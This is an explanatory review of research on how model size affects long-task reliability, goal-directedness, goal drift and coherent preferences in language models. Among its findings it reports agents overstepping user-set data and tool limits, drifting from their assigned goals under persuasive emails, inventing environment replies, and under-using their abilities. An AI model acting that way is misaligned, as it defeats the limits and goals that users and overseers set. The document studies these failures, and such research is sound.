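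In the test, a model had to take 2,048 steps on its own, each starting where the previous one ended. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point. Smaller models followed the correct path for a while and then stalled. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

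This test isolates the effect of model size unusually well, because the researchers could keep the task and the training method fixed. But variance here is how much the final positions differed between starting points, whereas in the question tests it was how much answers to the same question differed. The models always chose the most probable digit, so repeated attempts from the same starting point would have ended in the same place.

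The training method may also matter. These models learned from correct paths through teacher forcing, so they had little practice at recovering from their own errors. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts might reduce the variance faster. The largest of these models also had fewer parameters than some that Eldan and Li trained to write children's stories, so it is only loosely comparable to a modern agent.

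### Criticisms and replies

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that in most of the experiments on size, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The essay dismisses the upward slopes for Qwen3 as noise but accepts the synthetic optimizer as a clear exception.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the count depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He pointed to three settings that the paper shows side by side. Two of them, his earlier survey of researchers' impressions and the synthetic optimizer, have a clear upward trend. The third, the Qwen3 experiment, has mixed results. It is the only one of the three that compares ordinary language models of different sizes, so the critic seems to be right about language models.

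The remaining disagreement is small. Sohl-Dickstein calls the relationship with model size "complex" and claims only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more alike. Hägele and colleagues describe "an inconsistent relationship" in their revised blog post. They treat the effect of task length as their most robust finding, and the critical essay accepts that they could have reported it on its own.

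The essay also criticizes the measure. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence close to 100%, though it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model, but argues that the nearly perfect one would still be safer than a model with the proportions of variance and bias reversed, because its errors would not all push in one direction. A commenter adds that randomness can be a good strategy. A poker player who never bluffs at random is easy to beat, yet the measure could count skilled bluffing as incoherence.

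*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. When a question has four possible answers, perhaps only one can be plausibly defended in a short argument, but several can be in a long one. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. The nearly identical curves for Qwen3 models of different sizes fit this explanation well. It applies less easily to software repair, where the agent doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers.

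*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that most of the effect comes from models losing track of relevant information over a long text. The essay proposes repeating the goal just before the model acts and checking whether the failures disappear. This test would help distinguish forgetting a goal from being unable to reach it, but the essay reports no results.

### How the two results fit together

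Replying to the critical essay, a member of Hägele's team granted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and distinguished three things it can mean: how few mistakes a model makes, whether its mistakes are consistent between attempts, and whether the mistakes within one attempt are related. Sinha and colleagues used horizon length to measure how few mistakes models make, and they studied related mistakes within one attempt as self-conditioning. Hägele and colleagues measured only consistency between attempts.

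Size can affect horizon and error-incoherence differently. For example, two models might each try a 20-step task 100 times. The small one always fails at step five with the same wrong number. The large one succeeds 60 times and fails at various points in the other 40. The large model has a much longer horizon and, in everyday terms, stays on course better, but its error-incoherence is higher because its failures are less alike.

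The two groups also mean different things by a longer task. Sinha and colleagues chose the number of steps and kept every step equally easy. In most of the work by Hägele and colleagues, the model decided how long to reason, and a long answer often meant it was struggling. The two findings are therefore compatible. Reasoning greatly lengthens the tasks a model can finish, but its longest attempts at a given question are the least predictable.

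Self-conditioning, in which each mistake makes more mistakes likely, might contribute to the variance between attempts. If one attempt goes wrong by chance at step 10 and another at step 40, the two will end up far apart. Neither study tested this, and it can't be the whole explanation, since the Qwen3 reasoning models that showed scattered errors in one study were not affected by earlier wrong answers in the other.

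The running-total task repeated the instructions at every turn, so longer horizons are stronger evidence of reliability than of persistence. Agents often have to choose their own next step and handle unexpected events, where a larger model may have several advantages at once.

### Agent benchmarks within one model family

The largest gains from size appear when the smallest models can barely do the task. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), which lets researchers vary the length and difficulty of a task, scores for the ordinary Qwen3.5 models rose from 0.6% at 0.8 billion parameters to 74.7% at 27 billion. A mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token, reached 84.9%. The stronger models still did worse as tasks became longer or included more decoys.

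Scores rise less evenly with size in *AgentGym2* (2026), which is meant to resemble untidy real-world conditions. Qwen3 models without reasoning scored 8.70 at 8 billion parameters, 10.53 at 32 billion and 25.40 at 235 billion. The last increase is hard to attribute to size alone, because the largest model is a mixture of experts that uses fewer parameters for each token than the 32-billion-parameter one. The reasoning version of the largest model scored 5.31 points lower and used tools less often than any other model in the comparison, so the reasoning that helped with running totals doesn't always help an agent that needs to find information.

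*LUMINA* (2026) comes closer to the method of Sinha and colleagues, because it compares accuracy on individual steps with success on whole tasks in three artificial environments. Success fell sharply for both the 8- and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models as tasks grew longer. The researchers then gave larger models longer tasks so that all sizes succeeded about equally often, and the gap between step accuracy and task success seemed to be about the same at every size. This suggests that larger models can complete longer tasks mainly because they make fewer mistakes, and that they are no better at limiting the damage from a mistake.

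On some benchmarks, size makes little difference. *HABIT-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can work out a user's habits from weak evidence collected over a long period. With one memory system, accuracy rose only from 29.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 33.1% for the 235-billion-parameter one. With another, accuracy fell from 28.1% at 14 billion parameters to 25.0% at 32 billion, which is no better than guessing. Other parts of the test also changed between sizes, and *HABIT-Bench* warns that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

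Training can partly make up for smaller size. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) tested agents that type commands to a computer. On the longest setting, Qwen3-14B scored 22.0% with a standard method that alternates reasoning and action, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 28.3%. After reinforcement learning designed for the task, the 14-billion-parameter model scored in the same range as the larger one. Kimi-K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, was still well ahead at 53.3%, but it comes from a different developer and had different training.

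*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) makes a similar case with a 35-billion-parameter agent trained for long tasks. The agent scored 96.0% on GAIA, compared with 78.6% for a Qwen3.6 model of the same total size and 80.6% for Kimi-K2.6. On a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, however, it scored only 43.9%, compared with 62.1% for Kimi-K2.6.

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and handles failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that the effects of the harness and the model are hard to separate. It also lists as an open question whether long-horizon reliability improves with scale at all. The running-total experiment gives fairly clear evidence that it does for simple, repeated steps within two model families. Beyond that, the mixed results above are a good reason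 for caution.

The best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Sinha and colleagues report that METR's 2025 work found this horizon doubling about every seven months on software tasks, and METR's later estimates of the growth are faster still. Sinha and colleagues show that such growth is possible even if accuracy on each step improves by less and less.

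METR's trend can't isolate the effect of size, because it follows the leading models over time. Successive models differ in training text, post-training and use of reasoning as well as in size, and most of their developers do not publish parameter counts. METR also measures tasks by how long they take a person, rather than by the number of steps. A task that takes a person an hour might involve ten hard decisions or a thousand easy ones, so a longer time horizon could come from better judgement, fewer slips, or both.

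## Do larger models use their abilities for the goal they are given?

Success rates can't show whether a larger model does better because it has more ability or because it makes fuller use of the ability it has. For example, in a 2024 interim report, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, two OpenAI models ran a simulated business with a limited budget, and GPT-4o did better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on nearly every task. But GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by going over its budget, and was worse at arithmetic. It may have applied all the ability it had to making a profit and still done badly.

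The report counts competence as part of goal-directedness because an incompetent agent with a harmful goal is less dangerous. This definition is unhelpful for comparing models of different sizes.

### A score that allows for ability

Everitt and colleagues compare what an agent achieves with what it would achieve if it fully used its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

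The return is the agent's average result on the task, such as the height of a tower. The random return is the average result of choosing actions at random, and the full-use return is the result that the agent's abilities would allow. A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does the same as chance. A negative score means it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers have misjudged its abilities.

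Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A less able agent might manage 16 cm at best and 15.8 cm in practice, which gives (15.8 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 0.8. Its towers are shorter, but it is more goal-directed. (The figures are invented but realistic. Block heights in the experiment are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, so two random blocks average 15 cm and the tallest two of four average 17 cm.)

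### The block-building tasks

There are four main tasks, and each one combines abilities that Everitt and colleagues also test separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower, using a noisy measuring tool | Estimating the height of a block |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and state the answer | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
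| Plan and execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers | All five |

Each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the prompt includes an explanation that repeated measurements help. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm after one measurement and 0.4 cm after averaging four. While the model plans and builds, the software also has a 20% chance of replacing an action with a random one and a 20% chance of inserting a distracting Wikipedia passage.

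To predict full use on the information-gathering task, the researchers ask the model only to estimate the height of one block. They repeat this many times and record the errors. A simulation takes a set of blocks from the main task, adds a recorded error to each true height, and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. For example, if the true heights are 9.0, 8.2 and 8.0 cm and the errors are −0.3, −0.4 and +0.5 cm, the blocks seem 8.7, 7.8 and 8.5 cm tall. The simulation stacks the first and third, which make a tower of 17.0 cm, while the best possible tower is 17.2 cm. The average over 10,000 rounds is the full-use return.

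The simulations for the other tasks work similarly, using records of how many arrangements the model could list, how accurately it worked out their heights, and how closely its towers matched the ones it was told to build.

### What eight models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight closed models in March and April 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task and subtask with 30 random seeds, using three, four and five blocks. They also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

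Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure. Several models did reach it on the cognitive-effort task, which requires no measuring or building.

The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

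Taking fewer measurements can be sensible. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, remeasured only the two that seemed taller, and built the best possible tower. The drop in measurements is therefore weak evidence by itself. The score is lower because most models also chose worse blocks than their measuring accuracy would predict.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a similar habit. Agents had 50 rounds to find out which of two other agents was better at the work they delegated. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was worse. The experiment did not test whether the agents were able to explore more, so it can't show whether they failed to use an ability.

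GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. This lowered their goal-directedness score, which shows that the score is not a measure of ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on a test of whether a model rebuilds a tower of 15 blocks after it falls, except among the Gemini models. This suggests the score reflects a lasting property of each model, though all the evidence comes from one kind of environment.

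Encouragement had a moderate effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. The effect was clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, its towers were much shorter than its measuring ability predicted, which is surprising because its average score on the same task across three, four and five blocks was high.

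### Smaller and larger models from one developer

None of the three companies publishes the sizes of these models, so their product lines are the only guide to size. Google's Flash models are smaller than its Pro models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the three models that came closest to full goal-directedness, ahead of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is newer but also from the smaller line, was more goal-directed than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but those two differ in generation as well as size.

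Even product lines are an unreliable guide to model size across generations. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates the minimum sizes of 21 closed models from how much well-known text they have memorised. The estimates follow each developer's product lines, but in both of Google's lines, Flash and Pro, they rise about fourfold from one version to another. A newer Flash model might therefore be larger than an older Flash model, or even an older Pro model.

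Leaving out unfinished runs may also affect Everitt and colleagues' comparison. They excluded any run in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, which happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the larger and newer ones. In some of these runs, the model may have stopped working toward its goal, so excluding them could make the smaller models look more goal-directed than they are.

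### Whether the subtasks capture every ability

The score is accurate only if the estimate of what a model could do is accurate. If a task needs an ability that none of the subtasks tests, the estimated full-use return will be too high, and a lack of ability will look like a lack of goal-directedness. Larger models probably have more of any such ability, so the score could rise with size even if goal-directedness didn't.

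One such ability is planning how to combine the subtasks. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. On three of the four tasks, however, the researchers had to add a hint that a model's first arrangement might not be the best.

The full task also requires models to cope with a long conversation. To test whether this lowered their scores, the researchers had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, with at least as much text to process as in the full task. The models generally still did better than on the full task, so the length of the text can't explain most of the shortfall. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, which did worse in long conversations on the combined task with four or more blocks. Part of its low score may therefore reflect limited ability.

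The estimate can also be too low, because the subtasks reveal a model's full ability only if it does its best on them. A model that always measures a block once, whether measuring is the whole task or only part of it, makes the same errors in both settings. Its score will be close to 1 even though it could easily have measured more. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. The extra measurements that models took in the short task support this, but they don't show that any model took as many as it usefully could.

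Developers may also have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measuring. The score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so this training would make a model appear less goal-directed.

### Measuring goals from behaviour alone

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a different approach, which needs no separate tests of ability. They ask how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The set of predictions covers every level of competence, and the score uses the one that fits best:

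score = average log-probability of the agent's choices under the best goal-based prediction − average log-probability under random choice

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the first term is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50. Random choice gives ln(0.5) = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so the first term is 0 and the score is 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two options.

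The method can also search for a goal that the researchers don't know in advance. But a mouse with a poor sense of smell would score lower than one with a keen sense, even if both did their best to find the cheese. The score would therefore probably rise with the size of a language model, as success rates do, because larger models are more capable.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simple agents crossing a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. They did not test language models. They warn that applying the measure to a model's own text would tell us little, because any fixed behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if the goal can be to produce exactly that behaviour. They also say the calculation may be impractical for large problems.

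*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how researchers describe the agent and its goal. For example, a mouse's goal might be to eat a particular piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, or to stop being hungry. If a second mouse wants the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and calculating it soon becomes unmanageable.

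They accept that the method of Everitt and colleagues could deal with one problem they raise, that an agent may lack the capacity to reach its goal. Their objection is less serious when researchers give models of different sizes the same task and score them the same way. It is a stronger reason to doubt that a score from building towers would also apply to, say, running a business.

### Keeping to a goal over a long run

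An agent may start out pursuing its goal and gradually abandon it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, they told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They designed the simulation so that it couldn't do both. They then showed it emails and news articles that argued for the other goal but didn't order it to change.

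The main drift score compares a run with such pressure to a run without it. The score is the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

Arike and colleagues tested a cheaper and a more capable model from both Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o). The sizes of these models are also undisclosed. When simply told to maximise profit, the more capable models drifted more, with drift scores above 0.9 compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the cheaper ones. When also told that profit was their "one and only goal", all four drifted much less, and the more capable models improved more in relative terms.

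These models may simply respond more strongly to what they read, whether it is a firm instruction or an email from an investor. Some of this drift may also not be a failure, since a human manager with vague instructions might reasonably change course after hearing that the fund's investors care about emissions.

In another version, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then switch to cutting emissions. The more capable models did better. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest settings it was slightly slow to sell its old ones.

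To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though they call this evidence only suggestive. The mechanism resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in arithmetic, except that larger models did not resist it better in that study.

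Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted noticeably during 30 steps of pressure. They then had the models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Many continued in the wrong direction, including Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to the assigned goal. In the hardest version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

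GPT-5-mini's recovery suggests that a model from a smaller product line can resist drift well, and Qwen3-235B shows that a model with many parameters can still drift. Reasoning sometimes helped. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt partway through, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, but the reasoning version switched to the new one.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off over long conversations and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

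### Looking inside an agent

An agent can do its best and still fail because it misunderstands its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests for this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The model received a complete map of a maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

The model succeeded every time in a maze where it had to fetch a key to open a door. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it reached the goal in 71% of runs when one route had a useless key on it and 76% when there was no key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training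 text that keys matter in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the goal in the prompt.

They also trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal state. The reconstructions got about 70% of the squares right overall, but were imprecise about where the walls were. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that many failures came from a mistaken picture of the maze.

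This explanation is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the evidence for it. In an open area, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would look right on an inaccurate map by chance. The researchers could not reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal state, so they have not shown that the model uses the map they reconstructed. They tested only one model and left other sizes to future work.

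*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares two sizes of coding model from the Qwen2.5 family. The researchers tried to read the model's next sub-goal from its internal state. The faithfulness score for these readings rose from 78.9% at 14 billion parameters to 90.7% at 32 billion, and the score for whether the readings had a causal role rose from 62.5% to 91.7%. Training also made a large difference. At an early point in the text, the faithfulness score was 73.5% for the 32-billion-parameter coding model and 29.6% for a general model of the same size. A clearer internal sub-goal might help a model use its abilities, but these scores don't measure whether it does.

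### The missing test on open models

No published study seems to have applied Everitt and colleagues' formula to several sizes of one open model family, so we can't say whether larger models use a greater share of their abilities.

Some studies of open model families come close to answering this question. *CheeseBench* (2026) adapts rodent experiments for language models, including Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Success rose sharply above 3 billion parameters and then levelled off. The largest of these models scored 98% on learning simple rewards and 0% on a working memory test. But *CheeseBench* measures only success, so these results don't show how much of its ability a model used.

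*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits a user sets, such as which data and tools they may use. Three Mistral models completed between 81% and 83% of their tasks, so differences in ability complicate the comparison less. The 8-billion-parameter model overstepped its limits in 32% of cases, compared with 24% for the 14-billion model and 25% for the 24-billion one. This is modest evidence that larger models follow the whole instruction better, though all of the improvement came between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

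Comparing different families gives the opposite impression. Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed at least 90% of their tasks but overstepped the limits they were given in 43% to 61% of cases, while Llama models completed far fewer tasks and overstepped in fewer than 18%. An agent can therefore pursue the main goal effectively while ignoring its limits, and a score based only on task completion would not show this.

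Researchers could run the missing test now, because the code for the block tasks is public and families such as Qwen3 come in many sizes. They would need tasks that even the smallest models can usually finish, and would have to count unfinished runs as failures. They should also strongly encourage the models in the subtasks, so that the estimate of each model's ability is as close as possible to its best.

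## Do larger models have more stable preferences of their own?

Researchers who give a model a task also give it a goal, so task-based tests can't show whether the model has preferences of its own. The main evidence that models have their own preferences, and that these preferences are more consistent in larger models, comes from forced-choice experiments by Mazeika and colleagues. Their list of 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

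Later work supports the finding that models' choices roughly fit a ranking, but it is far less clear that size itself improves the fit or that the ranking has much effect on what a model does.

### How choices become utilities

For most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues gave a model each question ten times, at a setting that lets its answers vary. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. This is a statistical model in which the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average from one choice to the next. The chance of choosing x over y is:

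P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome and σ² is how much that utility varies. Φ turns the result into a probability using a bell curve, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The further apart the two outcomes' averages are, the more often the model should choose the one with the higher average.

Suppose the three outcomes are a 10% fall in global poverty, a kayak and $10, with average utilities of 1.2, 0.5 and 0. If each has a variance of 0.5, the square root in the formula is 1, and the predictions are as follows. (The utilities are invented.)

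| Choice | Difference in average utility | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in poverty over the kayak | 0.7 | 76% |
| Kayak over $10 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Fall in poverty over $10 | 1.2 | 88% |

These preferences are complete, because the model ranks every pair, and transitive, because all three choices follow the same order. If the model still usually chose the fall in poverty over the kayak, and the kayak over $10, but chose $10 over the fall in poverty 60% of the time, its preferences would form a cycle. No utilities could reproduce that cycle, because $10 would need both a higher and a lower average utility than the fall in poverty.

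A milder problem would arise if the model chose the fall in poverty over $10 only 65% of the time. Its preferences would not form a cycle, but 65% is well below the 88% that the other two choices imply. Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy figures would not reflect this gap, because they depend only on which outcome a model chose more often.

### What improves with scale

Mazeika and colleagues report results for 18 open and 5 closed models, though an appendix lists 28 open ones, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The larger models chose more decisively and answered more consistently when the same comparison appeared in a different form. The researchers treat this as a sign of completeness, but note that a model could be decisive and still rank outcomes at random.

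The test for cycles addresses that possibility. The researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets. The models' rate fell sharply with scale and was below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

The study also found that larger models came closer to weighing uncertain outcomes by their probabilities. A model that does this would give a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. The trend also appeared when models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by individual candidates.

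In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models that the researchers checked closely, the rankings also changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the question after a long software repair log. These two models' preferences are therefore hard to dismiss as accidents of phrasing.

The evidence that size makes preferences more consistent is weaker than the evidence that models' choices fit a ranking. For many of these trends, Mazeika and colleagues measured scale by a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Their list includes Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have almost the same number of parameters but come from different generations. A newer model may score higher because of better training text or post-training, and either might also make its choices more consistent. The trends show that more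 capable chat models have more consistent preferences, but size is only one reason a model is more capable.

Another difficulty is that some models answer "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Averaging over the two orders of the options turns these answers into an even split, which the Thurstonian model treats as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues defend this reading with an example from GPT-4o, which always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging also made the utilities fit much better across a wide range of models.

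This is a good defence for GPT-4o, which seems to have answered "A" only when the options were close in value. A model with half a billion parameters might answer "A" because it can't compare the options at all, and its answers would look the same. Larger models are less likely to have this habit, so part of the apparent gain in completeness may come from understanding the question better.

### A stricter test of coherence

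Philosophers often object to this kind of evidence because it is easy to find a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) therefore tested whether preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers the improved version to A, and A to B, but B to the improved version, its preferences form a cycle.

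They took outcomes from the list Mazeika's team had used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder from worst to best. To give an invented example, a treatment that relieves the symptoms of a disease might be in the middle of a ladder, with a complete cure near the top. People reviewed the ladders and marked 35 for revision. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to check that each step was a real improvement, which left 100 of the 146 ladders.

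Each model compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A ladder passed against a statement if the model chose each better version at least as often as any worse one. The table shows the share that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

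The medium-sized model did best both with and without reasoning, so coherence did not simply rise with size. Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may make small models more coherent than the models they learn from, but say this needs more research. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so only their order is known.

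The pass rates may understate the models' coherence, because one reversal anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. A model that got each of the six steps between the seven versions right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of the ladders, which is the score of GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning. The test is lenient in one respect, since a model that chooses all seven versions equally often passes without showing that it distinguishes between them.

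These results can be reconciled with a cycle rate below 1%, because a model could have a fairly reliable broad ranking and still be unreliable about small differences. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid impact will often be far apart in value, which makes them easy to rank. Versions of the same outcome are much closer in value.

Much of the trend found by Mazeika's team could also come from gains among the smallest models, which struggled with the question itself. A replication by Zhou and Ackerman (2026), *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, is consistent with this explanation. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models and used them to predict choices they had held back. Accuracy averaged 94.4%. Qwen3.5 9B, with only about 9 billion parameters, reached 93.6%, compared with 95.6% for the best model.

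These models differ in training as well as size, and three of the four sets of outcomes described numbers of lives saved, which are fairly easy to rank. Still, the narrow gap suggests that a well-trained model of modest size can have preferences about as coherent as those of much larger models, at least on questions like these.

### From stated choices towards goals

A model can have consistent preferences without having goals. A model with goals should also value the means of reaching them, and should choose what it prefers even when it isn't limited to two options. Mazeika and colleagues tested for both behaviors.

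To test whether models value means for the ends they lead to, the researchers wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two possible starting situations and two possible results. Suppose working hard gives a 70% chance of promotion and coasting gives 20%. If promotion is worth 1 and no promotion is worth 0, someone who cares only about the result should value working hard at 0.7 and coasting at 0.2. The researchers looked for values of the two results that would best explain a model's utilities for all four situations. The mismatch was smaller in more capable models. It stayed large when they used unrealistic probabilities, such as a lower chance of promotion for people who work hard.

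They interpret this as evidence that models value some things as means to an end. But people write approvingly of hard work, partly because it tends to lead to success. A model could learn that approval from text without working out any consequences, and its utilities would still fit the realistic probabilities better. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A useful follow-up would be to describe to the model an unfamiliar world in which coasting leads to promotion, and check whether its preference changes.

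In the other test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The researchers checked whether each answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. Larger models chose that option more often, and the largest did so more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

This shows that the utilities predict more than the choice between "A" and "B". But a model that names a painting is still only answering a question about an imaginary fire. A small model may also fail to name its favourite because it can't recall the museum's collection, so some of the increase may reflect knowledge.

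### Comparing preferences with actions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose under real constraints. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the general principles models state with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios. The results of such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

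*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) showed this by changing the answers that models could give. When a model could say it was neutral or decline to answer about its general values, the researchers could discard its weak preferences. The remaining preferences matched its forced choices in scenarios much better. But when the model could also decline to choose in the scenarios, it often did, and the match fell to around zero or below. Telling a model to follow its stated values did not reliably improve the match.

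On this evidence, many of the preferences that models show under forced choice are weak or absent when they are allowed not to choose. The method used by Mazeika's team requires an answer to every question, so it probably makes a model seem to care about more outcomes than it does. An even split between two options can indicate indifference, but a slight lean towards one still counts as a preference.

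Zhou and Ackerman tested more directly whether preferences motivate a model. They fitted utilities for each of seven models, then gave each model writing tasks framed as a competition: an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure and a translation from Chinese. They told the model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. In one version of each task, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third.

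Three other language models then judged which piece of work was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised. If the model worked harder for outcomes it ranked highly, the work it did for those outcomes should have won more often. That work won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

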